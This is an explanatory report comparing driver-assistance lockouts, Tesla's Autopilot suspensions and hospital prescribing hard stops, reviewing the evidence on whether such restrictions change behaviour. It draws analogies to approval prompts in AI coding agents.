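China has written its own mandatory standard. The September 2025 draft required cars to detect when drivers took their hands off the wheel or looked away, warn them, and disengage safely if they didn't respond. *China proposes national safety standards for level-2 driver assistance systems* (Li, 2025) also describes a timed lockout in the draft. The car would have to disable driver assistance for at least 30 minutes if inattention had triggered risk mitigation, or if the driver repeatedly let go of the wheel or looked away. Either condition could trigger a lockout sooner than the UN rule, which requires one only after a second emergency stop procedure.

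Unlike a lockout tied to the drive, a 30-minute timer would outlast a 15-minute commute, and switching the car off and on wouldn't necessarily restore the system. On a four-hour motorway journey, a driver locked out in the first hour could have the system back for most of the trip.

Regulators have approved the final standard, GB 47955-2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*. The 30-minute minimum lockout is confirmed only for the 2025 draft. Gasgoo's article on the final standard gives no lockout length, and neither does its *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard*, which covers the version the drafters completed in April 2026. That version kept continuous hand and eye detection, with graded warnings that end in an order to take over immediately.

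Cars may not change as soon as the standard takes effect. The April version gave models seeking new approval 13 months from that date to meet every requirement, and models with existing approval 25 months. If the final text kept those periods, the deadlines are February 2028 and February 2029. Gasgoo puts the share of new passenger cars in China with these systems at 70% in 2026, so the standard will eventually affect many drivers.

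### The IIHS safeguard ratings

IIHS can't compel carmakers to act, but its ratings are meant to encourage stronger safeguards. Its criteria require a car to begin two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a visual warning, within 10 seconds of the driver looking away or having no hands ready to steer. Before 20 seconds, the car should add a third kind of alert or start to slow down.

If the driver still doesn't respond, IIHS looks for three emergency measures. The car should begin slowing down within 35 seconds of the driver disengaging, because anyone who doesn't respond to alerts for that long is either in distress or misusing the system. It should call emergency responders or a staffed helpline. It should also lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the drive. The lockout is aimed at drivers who were ignoring the alerts, since a driver who has fainted needs the first two measures.

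When IIHS published its first ratings in March 2024, only General Motors' system met all three emergency requirements. Of the other 13 systems, five met two, five met one and three met none. IIHS still rated the GM system only marginal overall. It could change lanes without any input from the driver, and it switched off lane centring when the driver steered by hand, which IIHS believes discourages drivers from staying involved.

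Overall, IIHS rated one system acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The acceptable system, Teammate on the Lexus LS, began audible and visual alerts four seconds after the test driver looked away with both hands occupied. It started an emergency slowdown after 16 seconds. The same car was also available with a simpler system that took no emergency action.

IIHS rated both Tesla systems poor, but it had tested software from before the December 2023 recall. Carmakers were already updating other systems too, and IIHS expected rapid improvement, so the ratings are best read as a record of early 2024.

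### How the schemes compare

Only Tesla's suspension depends on a count that carries over from one drive to the next. Under the UN rule and the IIHS criteria, a lockout needs to last only for the current run cycle or drive.

Even that short restriction can be a real inconvenience in a car. To end a run-cycle lockout early, a driver on a motorway would have to find somewhere to stop, switch the car off and restart it. A developer could open a new session with her coding agent in seconds, so a session-long lockout would inconvenience her much less unless the product carried it over to her next session.

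| Scheme | Trigger | Restriction | Duration | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockout, Tesla | Driver ignores a full series of escalating warnings | No self-driving features | Rest of the drive | Next drive |
| Suspension, Tesla | Five strikeouts on one car; three on the 2012–2020 Model S | No Autosteer or Full Self-Driving; cruise control remains | One week | Access returns after the week; before a suspension, a strikeout expires after 3.5 days without another |
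| UN Regulation 171, UNECE | Prolonged inattention, at least when it triggers more than one emergency stop procedure | Driver can't activate the system | Rest of the run cycle | Next start of the car |
| China's 2025 draft, Li | Inattention triggers risk mitigation, or the driver repeatedly lets go or looks away | Car disables the system | At least 30 minutes; final length unconfirmed | End of the set time |
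| Rating criteria, IIHS | Driver ignores alerts until the emergency procedure begins, within 35 seconds | Driver can't restart the automation | Rest of the drive | Next drive |

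## Do lockouts make drivers more attentive?

Drivers learn to respond before a lockout comes, but this doesn't mean they learn to watch the road. Mueller and colleagues followed 14 new Autopilot users for a month. The drivers ignored fewer alerts and were locked out less often as the month went on, but they increasingly took their hands off the wheel and did other things around the time of the alerts.

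### A month with Autopilot

None of the 14 drivers had used partial automation before. Twelve were men, and the average age was 39. Each got half an hour of instruction in a parked Tesla Model 3 and an hour of practice on the road, then used the car as their own for four weeks. Cameras recorded the driver's face and hands, the central screen and the road ahead. Together the drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered an alert about once every three miles.

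The researchers separated alerts that the driver cleared during the silent first stage from escalated alerts, which continued past that stage. The rates in the table are per 1,000 miles of Autopilot driving and come from a statistical model that accounts for differences between drivers, while the lockout figures are simple counts.

| Week | First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
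|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

By the fourth week, the rate of first-stage alerts had risen 26% and the rate of escalated alerts had fallen 64%. The size of that fall is uncertain (95% confidence interval 23% to 83%) because there were only 38 escalated alerts in the first week and nine in the fourth.

The drivers had replaced a few long lapses with many short ones. Multiplying the alert rates by the average length of an alert gives roughly 16 minutes of active alerts per 1,000 miles in the first week and 17 in the fourth. Escalated alerts made up just over a minute of that total in the first week and less than half a minute in the fourth.

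This may still have made the driving safer. In the ten seconds before an escalated alert, drivers spent about half their time on something unrelated to driving, such as handling a phone or eating, compared with about a quarter before a first-stage alert. The escalations that disappeared therefore probably involved some of the worse lapses, and other research links longer lapses to a higher risk of crashing. But IIHS points out that short lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them are of little use.

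### Hands, eyes and phones

The researchers coded video from ten seconds before each alert until ten seconds after it. Around first-stage alerts, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth, and the share they spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by nine points. When drivers took both hands off the wheel within ten seconds of an alert ending, they did so about a second sooner in the fourth week than in the first.

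These clips cover only a small part of the driving, at most an eighth of the time with Autopilot on if the average speed was 60 mph, and they leave out any driver who never set off an alert. This could distort the trend. If drivers had learned to grip the wheel in a way the torque sensor could detect, fewer alerts would have gone to people who were already holding it, and hands-off driving would make up more of the clips even if nobody let go more often.

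That can't be the whole explanation, because hands-off alerts also became more common per mile. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of alerts in the first week and 43% in the fourth. Applying those shares to the first-stage rates gives about 50 hands-off alerts per 1,000 miles in the first week and about 190 in the fourth. The estimate is rough, since the video didn't always show the driver's hands, but a better grip is unlikely to explain a rise that large.

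The change in where drivers looked was much smaller. Around first-stage alerts, they spent nine percentage points more of their time looking down or over their shoulders, but eight points less looking at the central screen, so the share of time they spent looking at the road can hardly have changed. New owners may need the screen less as they get to know the car. This finding is less certain than the one about hands, because the researchers couldn't code eye movements for about a third of these alerts, often because of darkness or sunglasses.

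The alerts also drew drivers' eyes from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage alert, 56% during it and 74% afterwards. Most of the drop came from drivers looking at the screen where the silent alert appeared. Each of these alerts lasted only about three seconds, but by the fourth week drivers were getting one every three miles.

### The 16 lockouts

Ten of the 14 drivers never had a lockout. Of the other four, one had 12, one had two, and two had one each. Any conclusion about how people respond to lockouts therefore depends mostly on the driver who had 12.

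That driver did improve. All the drivers together had only seven lockouts after the first week, so at least five of this driver's 12 came in the first week, and at most one came in the fourth. But the first lockout wasn't enough to change the habit. The two drivers who had a single lockout may have learned from it immediately, or they may have been unlucky once and never come close to another.

The weekly counts also don't adjust for how far people drove. If the driver with 12 lockouts used Autopilot less as the month went on, lockouts would have fallen even if that person drove the same way. A similar effect may have contributed to the fall in escalated alerts, which was 76% in the raw counts but 64% after the model adjusted for mileage and differences between drivers.

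The study also doesn't separate the effect of the lockout from that of the rest of the emergency stage. The continuous tone, the slowdown and the loss of Autosteer happen together, and a driver might be trying to avoid any of them. A car that slowed and sounded the tone but then let the driver switch Autosteer back on might have had the same effect.

The lockout did stop some drivers from turning Autopilot back on, which the tone and the slowdown would not have done. After five of the 16 lockouts, the driver tried to turn the system back on, in two cases within two seconds, but had to steer for the rest of the trip. Mueller and colleagues take these attempts as a sign that, for some people, a slowdown works better when paired with a lockout.

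Lockouts can have this benefit even if drivers learn nothing from them. It depends on people paying more attention when they drive without automation, and there is better evidence for that than for drivers learning.

### Stronger warnings in a Volvo

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, compared the same people driving with and without automation. They lent Volvo S90 sedans to 29 drivers from the Boston area for four weeks each. Volvo's system, Pilot Assist, also uses a torque sensor and prompts drivers to steer when it detects no hands on the wheel.

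The drivers were more likely to eat, groom themselves, or use a phone or the car's controls when Pilot Assist was on than when driving manually. A lockout that returns a distracted driver to manual driving may therefore make her more attentive for the rest of the trip, although nobody in this trial was forced to switch. People may also turn on Pilot Assist when the road is easy and they want a free hand, so the automation may not be the only cause of the difference.

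Volvo updated the system twice during the trial, creating three groups of drivers. Ten people drove before either update, and ten drove after the first, which kept the steering assistance on more continuously. The last nine drove after the second, which made the hands-on warning more urgent by turning the icon from amber to red as the warning continued and replacing the repeating tones with pulsing ones.

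The last group had the strongest warnings but was the most distracted. Its members spent 22.6% of their time on highways and similar roads doing something with their hands and eyes other than driving, compared with 13.4% and 11.8% in the earlier groups. These figures include manual driving. With Pilot Assist on, the last group's share was above 30% throughout the month, according to IIHS.

The warnings probably didn't cause this. For the last group, the researchers recruited people who did more highway driving, and the training emphasized the benefits of the automation more. One or two phone users could also have moved the average in a group of nine. Still, any benefit of the louder warnings was too small to detect amid these differences.

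The trial also suggests why a warning about hands might do little for attention. In all three groups, drivers had a hand, knee or leg on the wheel more than 99% of the time, but they were distracted at least 11% of the time. Most of the distraction therefore happened while drivers were touching the wheel, when a system that monitors only the wheel would not warn them.

### Learning to attend or learning the timing

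Tesla lockouts may have fallen because drivers found the emergency stage unpleasant enough that they began to supervise the car properly. Or drivers may have learned how long the silent alert lasts and how little it takes to clear it, and then returned to what they were doing. Either change would produce fewer escalated alerts and lockouts.

A driver who has learned to supervise, with her hands on the wheel as Tesla requires, should set off fewer first-stage alerts. A driver who has learned the timing of the alerts has no reason to avoid them, since she only has to nudge the wheel to clear one. First-stage alerts and hands-off driving both increased, which favours the explanation that drivers learned the timing. IIHS president David Harkey drew the same conclusion, saying that drivers will nudge the wheel if they are trained to treat that as paying attention.

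But some of the evidence points the other way. The first alert is silent, so a driver who clears it within three seconds has either seen it or happened to move the wheel in time. The drivers may have learned to give the car some of their attention, which is less than Tesla asks for but better than some of them did in the first week. They may also have come to trust the system enough to watch the road with their hands in their laps, which is consistent with the steady share of time they spent looking at the road.

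Mueller and colleagues conclude that lockouts and slowdowns effectively deter excessive misuse, both in the moment and over the longer term. The immediate effect is well supported, since a driver who has lost Autosteer can't keep misusing it. But the study can't establish the longer-term effect, because all 14 drivers had the same safeguards. We don't know how drivers would have changed over a month in a car that sounded the same alerts but never locked them out.

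The missing comparison could strengthen or weaken the case for lockouts. In the first two Volvo groups, drivers became more distracted with Pilot Assist in the second half of the month. If drivers generally become more distracted as they get comfortable with automation, the Tesla drivers might have let go of the wheel even more without the threat of a lockout. But they were also getting used to an unfamiliar car, and people who take 15 seconds to notice a small icon in their first week may take three seconds in their fourth, even if missing it has no consequences.

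A second group of 14 drivers wouldn't have settled whether lockouts make drivers more attentive. One person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the result would have depended largely on which group that person was in. A useful trial would need many more drivers and would have to measure where they looked throughout the trip rather than only around the alerts.

### Drivers who don't know why the system stopped

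A lockout can teach a driver to pay attention only if she knows what it was for. In an IIHS survey of 600 owners who used partial automation, about 40% of the users of two systems with lockouts said they had experienced one, and some of them misunderstood what it was. The 40% is higher than the four in 14 drivers in the Tesla study, as expected, since the surveyed owners had used their systems for longer than a month.

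Mueller and colleagues, who discuss the survey, suggest that the drivers who tried to reactivate Autopilot had either missed the lockout message or not understood it. The message didn't mention that the driver had ignored a series of alerts, so drivers could easily have mistaken the lockout for a fault.

The survey also found that regular users considered attention reminders only mildly annoying but emergency measures such as lockouts far more unpleasant. This suggests that lockouts deter people who understand them. For people who don't, the unpleasantness may only make them trust the car less.

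An AI product could easily avoid this problem because it can show a longer explanation than a car, which has a few seconds to get its message across to someone steering through traffic. If the developer's coding agent stopped running commands on Thursday afternoon, the message could list the three approvals that led to the restriction and show her what each command would have done.

### The inquiry into Tesla's recall

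Tesla's one-week suspension is closer to what an AI company might do to a repeat offender, and far more people have been subject to it. The evidence on whether it works is weaker, because Tesla introduced it to its whole fleet as part of a recall.

The recall followed an investigation in which NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) excludes 489 of them, for example because Autopilot was off, the other vehicle was at fault or there was too little data. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In another 111, the driver accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering and the car left the road. In the other 145, the car left a road that was wet or otherwise slippery. The agency concluded that Autopilot made drivers confident in it but did too little to keep them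 engaged. It also found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role.

NHTSA opened its inquiry into the recall on 25 April 2024, the day it closed that investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update. According to NHTSA's May letter to Tesla, nine were collisions with something in the car's path, six were losses of control on slippery roads and five followed an accidental override of the steering. The first nine are the most likely to involve inattention.

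These 20 crashes show that the update didn't prevent every crash of the kind NHTSA was worried about, but not whether it prevented some. To judge that, the agency would need to compare crash rates before and after the update, counted in the same way. NHTSA gave no Autopilot mileage for the updated cars, and there is none for the 467 earlier crashes either. As a hypothetical example, 20 crashes would be one for every 20 million miles if the updated cars had driven 400 million miles on Autopilot by then, but one for every five million if they had driven 100 million.

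Even a reliable fall in the crash rate would be weak evidence of the suspension's effect, because Tesla made other changes that could also have affected the rate. The suspension was one of five changes in the recall. Tesla also made the alerts larger, monitored drivers more closely just after they turned Autopilot on and as they approached traffic lights and stop signs, and offered a new way to activate the system. Outside the recall, it released an update to reduce crashes on wet roads.

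Suspending drivers could make them safer without measurably reducing crashes across a fleet of two million cars. If the drivers Tesla suspends accounted for 4% of Autopilot crashes, and suspension halved their risk afterwards, total crashes would fall by 2%, which is too small a change to detect in a count of 20. The threat of suspension might also improve the behavior of drivers who are never suspended, but that effect would be mixed with the effects of the other four changes.

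NHTSA's tests with the cabin camera covered were about the timing of warnings, so they don't show how drivers behave after a suspension. But the agency's letter to Tesla requested data that could show this. It asked for the dates of every strike, strikeout and suspension for each car, and for the weekly number of hands-on-wheel warnings and miles driven with Autopilot on, for cars with and without the update. NHTSA reached no conclusion in the opening summary or the letter, and it is unclear whether it has since closed the inquiry.

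Comparing updated cars with those without the update is no longer practical. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars had received it by January 2026. The remaining 1% may well be unusual, for instance because their owners seldom drive them.

With the dates of individual suspensions, researchers could compare the same car before and after, but a simple comparison would overstate the penalty's effect. Tesla suspends people after a bad run, and bad runs tend to end by themselves. A driver who averages one strikeout a month will occasionally have five, lose Autopilot for a week and then go back to one a month, even if the suspension taught them nothing. A fairer comparison would be between drivers who had just reached the limit and drivers who had stopped one strikeout short of it, since the two groups should be much alike apart from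 the suspension. Researchers would also have to count strikeouts per mile on Autopilot, because a driver who hardly uses the system after a suspension will get very few.

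## What happened when hospitals made alerts harder to override?

The evidence on prescribing alerts is stronger than the evidence on Tesla's suspension because hospital researchers can randomly assign clinicians to different versions of an alert. In a trial at two Philadelphia hospitals, clinicians dropped orders for a risky drug combination far more often when the system blocked them than under the usual practice. But four patients had to wait for a drug they needed, and the trial ended early. The same research group found no measurable effect from a milder alert that asked clinicians for a reason before letting the order through.

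### How prescribing software issues alerts

When a clinician orders a drug on a computer, the software checks the order against the patient's record for problems such as an allergy, a second drug that interacts with the first, or a dose too high for someone with weak kidneys. If the order matches one of the software's rules, an alert appears. The clinician can leave a passive alert unanswered, but must respond to an interruptive alert, usually a pop-up, before continuing. Yale researchers say that between 6% and 8% of orders trigger an alert, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*.

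Government money helped spread these alerts through American hospitals. A 2009 law rewarded hospitals for adopting certified electronic records, and almost all general hospitals had them by 2014, up from 59% a year earlier. To earn the reward at that stage, a hospital had to keep its drug-interaction and drug-allergy checks switched on throughout the reporting period. This history comes from *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ).

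In the 1990s and 2000s, a few leading hospitals built their own alert systems and refined them for their own patients. One early randomised trial found that such a system cut the errors that nobody caught in time by 55%. Software vendors now supply most systems and tailor them less to each hospital. AHRQ still finds moderately strong evidence that prescribing alerts reduce medication errors, and weaker evidence that they prevent injuries from drugs. But the studies generally didn't measure both benefits and harms, so the agency couldn't estimate the net effect.

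### How often clinicians override alerts

Clinicians override most of the alerts they see, often with good reason. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a systematic review of 23 studies, found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The rates were 56.3% to 95.6% for drug-interaction alerts and 46% to 95% for allergy alerts. These figures don't all measure the same thing, because researchers count acceptance in two main ways, as Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019) found in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*. Some count clicks on the button that cancels or changes the order. Others search the patient's chart for any later change. A doctor who closes a warning about warfarin, a blood thinner, and then lowers the dose has overridden the alert by the first method and accepted it by the second. Three studies used both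 methods on the same alerts, and in one of them acceptance was 18% by clicks and 47% by charts.

Responses to alerts can also make clinicians look more careful than they are. Some systems let a doctor override an alert by promising to monitor the patient, and some researchers count that promise as acceptance. In one study that Hussain and colleagues cite, charts contained evidence of monitoring in only 36% of the cases where the doctor had promised it. Similarly, a coding agent's approval log records the user's answer but little about what the user did next.

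### What causes alert fatigue

Hospitals usually attribute high override rates to alert fatigue, but the term covers at least two processes. A clinician may receive so many alerts that she lacks the time or concentration to pick out the useful ones. Or she may respond less and less to a particular alert because she has seen it before. The first problem calls for fewer uninformative alerts, while redesigning a familiar alert so that clinicians notice it again might help with the second.

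*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as flu vaccines, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

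Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians who saw more patients weren't less likely to accept reminders, so a heavy workload alone didn't explain the overrides.

Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found no pattern of clinicians accepting them less often in the following months. But in an earlier study of alerts inviting doctors to recruit patients into a clinical trial, the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Refusals among Anthropic's testers fell within a single session, and neither result is much evidence about changes that fast. Monthly averages would hide a decline that started over each day.

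The link between repeating reminders and ignoring them could run in both directions. Clinicians may learn from repetition that a reminder isn't worth reading, but ignoring a reminder may also cause it to reappear at the patient's next visit. An observational study can't fully separate these two effects, though it does give hospitals a reason to try removing repeats before they blame the clinicians who dismiss them.

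Researchers still have no agreed way of telling whether a clinician has alert fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with explicit criteria for deciding whether fatigue is present. That review used the number of alerts as a proxy. Most of the others reported how many alerts were shown or overridden, but neither count explains why a clinician dismissed an alert.

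The right remedy depends on why clinicians override alerts. Ray and colleagues argue that if clinicians override every type of alert at a similarly high rate, fatigue is a plausible explanation and more specific alerts may help. If they override one type far more than the rest, they may be misjudging its importance, or it may be poorly designed. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. That requires judging which responses were appropriate, and only three of the 22 reviews reported how many overrides were inappropriate.

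Timing can also make people dismiss an alert they would otherwise have used. Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly closed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. Making such an alert harder to close would delay clinicians without making the alert more relevant to their task.

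### The nearly hard stop

Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to have bleeding complications. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, considered this one of the very few drug interactions that researchers had shown to matter, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. Doctors were ignoring ordinary warnings, so Strom and his colleagues built one that was difficult to ignore.

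They randomly divided 1,981 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals into two groups. In one group, the new alert appeared whenever a clinician ordered either drug for a patient already taking the other, or ordered both together. A window displayed a message that the system couldn't process the order. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* describes two ways past it. The clinician could enter that the antibiotic was for preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weakened immune systems, or telephone the pharmacist. The first option didn't need anyone else's agreement, so the alert wasn't quite a hard stop.

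The control group worked under the hospitals' existing practice, in which a pharmacist recommended stopping the combination, according to Penn Medicine and the trial's registry entry (reproduced in Veeva's *Computer Stop Order Alert to Prevent Concurrent Prescribing of Trimethoprim/Sulfamethoxazole and Warfarin*). HealthExec reports that the pharmacist did this by telephone. HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm than Good?* instead describes an easily dismissed pop-up. If the registry is right, the trial compared a software block with a colleague's advice, so it can't show how much better the block was than a milder pop-up.

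The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert. Clinicians in the group with the block gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. At the control group's rate, clinicians with the block would have given about 26 desired responses, so the block appears to have changed about 85 orders. After adjustment, the odds of reordering in the group with the block were 0.12 times those in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33).

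The ten-minute limit affects how to read both percentages. If a pharmacist called the prescriber after half an hour and persuaded her to change the order, the change would have come too late to count. In the other group, a clinician who meant to phone the pharmacist but forgot would have counted as a success, even if her patient needed the drug.

Two patients got the antibiotic late and two got warfarin late. According to HCPLive, Strom thought the clinicians had probably become distracted partway through and never made the call. David Bates, a Boston physician who wrote an editorial about the trial, was especially worried about the antibiotic, because it is the best treatment for some serious infections. He judged that going without it was riskier for patients with those infections than taking it with warfarin.

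The university's ethics board ended the trial after six months. None of the four patients came to harm, according to Penn Medicine. The board had originally objected to the study because it thought the block was so obviously better that denying it to the control group's patients would be unethical. It agreed to the trial only on condition that someone monitored it for harm.

About 85 orders were changed, and four of them, or roughly one in 21, involved delays. This doesn't show whether the block did more good than harm, because nobody knows how many of the other orders would have led to bleeding. The hospitals dropped the warning anyway but kept the pharmacists' calls, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016). About 300 of their patients a year continued to receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some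 people who have HIV.

### Asking for a reason

The same research group tested a softer alert for combining warfarin with non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (painkillers such as ibuprofen), which can also cause bleeding. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to this alert or to the passive one that came with the commercial software. The new alert asked for a "reason for override", according to Veeva's *Warfarin and non steroidal anti inflammatory drugs NSAID customized alert*.

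| | Nearly hard stop | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Drug combined with warfarin | Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | Anti-inflammatory painkiller |
| What the clinician had to do to continue | Enter one specific use or phone the pharmacist | Give a reason |
| What the control group received | Advice from a pharmacist | Passive message |
| Desired responses to the new alert | 111 of 194 (57.2%) | 114 of 464 (25%) |
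| Desired responses in the control group | 20 of 148 (13.5%) | 154 of 560 (28%) |

Clinicians who had to give a reason were no more likely to drop the order. The adjusted odds of inappropriate ordering were 1.22 times those in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). That range is consistent with a moderate effect in either direction, but not with an effect close to the size of the block's.

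The two trials involved different drugs and control groups, so alert design may not explain the whole gap between 57.2% and 25%. But the difference in effort is large. A doctor can give a reason in seconds without changing her mind, whereas phoning a pharmacist takes longer and means explaining the order to someone who may disagree. If the developer's coding agent asked her to type a reason before each risky command, she could soon be typing "needed for migration" as automatically as she now clicks "approve".

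Hussain and colleagues found a similar pattern in a broader review of 39 articles on medication alerts that clinicians were free to override. Neither asking for a reason nor offering shortcuts for common corrections appeared to increase acceptance. Only matching alerts to people's roles did, for instance by sending some to pharmacists, who could then raise the problem with the prescriber. The reviewers suggest that a colleague may deliver advice more tactfully, and that delegating the check leaves the prescriber with less to think about.

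The Philadelphia control group is a reason not to expect too much from this. Pharmacists advised its clinicians, who still reordered the drug within ten minutes 86.5% of the time. A second person may help more when their agreement is required than when they only give advice, although the trial's short time limit makes the comparison uncertain.

Interrupting people can work when they would otherwise see no alert. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, a 2026 study of patients with bacterial sinusitis, compared prescriptions before and after a clinic alert went live. Beforehand, the software logged when the alert would have appeared but showed it to no one. The share of patients who got the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30% after the change. Strom's control group, by contrast, already had a passive warning, which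 may have provided much of the benefit any message could. All four studies of purely passive alerts in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reported better prescribing.

The sinusitis study had no randomised control group, so other changes at the clinics might have contributed to the rise. To check for this, the researchers tracked advice on supportive care, which the alert wasn't meant to affect. They found no significant change, which makes a general improvement in care a less likely explanation.

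The study's override figures suggest that clicks can be a poor way to judge users. Clinicians bypassed the alert only 58 of the 3,037 times it appeared (about 2%), yet 70% of the patients in the later group still didn't get the best treatment. Clinicians took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge the alert. A product that restricted people for bypassing it would have missed most of the prescriptions that fell short.

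Hospitals are also finding cheaper ways to run randomised trials. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* (2026) describes a feasibility trial at University College Hospital in London. It tested an alert suggesting that patients with acute heart failure drink less fluid. The hospital's record system identified the patients, assigned them at random and collected the results during normal care, without a dedicated research team. An AI company controls its own software, so it could compare versions of a prompt similarly.

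### Thirty-two studies of hard stops

The Philadelphia trial tested one alert for one pair of drugs, but in 2018 Powers and colleagues at Yale reviewed 32 studies of hard stops. At least 79% of the studies that measured how clinicians delivered care found an improvement, as did at least 79% of those that measured patients' health. According to TechTarget, individual studies reported fewer blood clots in trauma patients, fewer allergic-type reactions to drugs and fewer unnecessary scans for lower back pain.

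Weaker study designs may have inflated these shares. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, which covers prescribing alerts of all kinds, 50 of the 56 studies without randomisation found better prescribing, compared with 8 of the 13 randomised trials. Hospitals that install an alert may also be trying to fix the same problem in other ways, and a before-and-after comparison attributes all of the improvement to the alert. Organisations may also be less likely to write up an alert that failed.

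Only four of the studies in the Yale review compared hard stops directly with soft ones, and hard stops did better in three. One of the three found that blocking duplicate laboratory tests saved significantly more money than a warning that clinicians could override. The fourth tested alerts that reminded staff to renew orders for physical restraints. Both versions worked better than no alert, and they didn't differ in how many orders staff placed or how quickly staff renewed them. A soft stop may be enough when people have forgotten something they were willing to do.

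None of the four studies compared how often patients came to harm under each type of alert. That is a serious gap, because the main worry about hard stops is that they will block an order the patient needs. Hussain and colleagues, citing the Yale review, note that hard stops have sometimes kept patients from getting potentially life-saving treatment in time.

In three of the ten studies that reported on user experience, acceptance of the hard stops was poor, and some clinicians avoided the blocked form or entered false information. Researchers who saw better acceptance attributed it to involving users in the design, revising the alert several times and responding quickly to complaints. One team thought clinicians had accepted its hard stops because the stops were rare.

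### Choosing which orders to block

After the Philadelphia trial, Strom argued that hospitals should use hard stops very sparingly, when there is no acceptable alternative to stopping the order. His example was a pregnant woman prescribed isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects.

An order is a good candidate for blocking only if it is harmful when mistaken and rarely the right choice, which is a stricter test than severity alone. The combination of warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole was dangerous and well documented, so it would have ranked near the top of any list based on severity. A hard stop on it still caused trouble because some patients needed both drugs.

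The same distinction applies to a coding agent. Deleting a customer table can be disastrous, but developers often have good reason to delete tables, so a block would frequently stop legitimate work. Developers almost never need to send the company's passwords to an unknown outside server, so a product could block that command with much less risk of interrupting legitimate work, even if both commands triggered the same red warning.

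Many hospitals already sort alerts into tiers by severity. The most serious might open a pop-up in a striking colour, while minor ones appear at the side of the screen without interrupting. Hussain and colleagues found no sign that tiering increased acceptance of alerts across the studies they reviewed. But they deliberately excluded hard stops, so their review doesn't show what happens when a hospital makes its top tier impossible to dismiss and quietens the rest.

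Screening out weak alerts may do more than making strong ones more prominent. In the primary care practices studied in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, the software showed only drug-interaction alerts that had passed a check for clinical importance, and clinicians accepted 40% of the 24,849 they received. The New York clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of their drug alerts. The two groups worked in different places with different software, and the New York figure includes allergy alerts, so screening can't explain the whole difference. Still, the result is consistent with people reading alerts more when they are usually worth reading.

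Some recent evidence also suggests that interaction alerts can help patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites a Dutch randomised trial in which the alerts reduced the use of high-risk drug combinations and shortened stays in intensive care. However, 10 of the 13 randomised trials in that review reported only what clinicians prescribed, rather than how patients fared.

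### Clinicians who override the most

None of these measures took away a clinician's access, so the trials can't show whether the threat of losing it would have made anyone read the alerts more carefully.

The four delayed treatments are still relevant to lockouts. The delays began when a block left a clinician with an unfinished task, which she then had to remember to complete another way. A lockout can leave more than one task unfinished. If it stops the developer's agent halfway through moving the customer records, some will be in the old database and some in the new one, and she will have to sort them out by hand or wait until the lockout ends.

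Hospitals have the data they would need to restrict individual clinicians. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* analyzed three years of alerts about drugs that are risky for patients with poor kidney function. The software showed 4,120 of these alerts to 584 prescribers, who overrode 78.2% of them. The 25 heaviest overriders rejected 95% of theirs. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* identified the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates to examine a sample of their decisions. Both studies identified these people for research, and neither describes any penalty for them.

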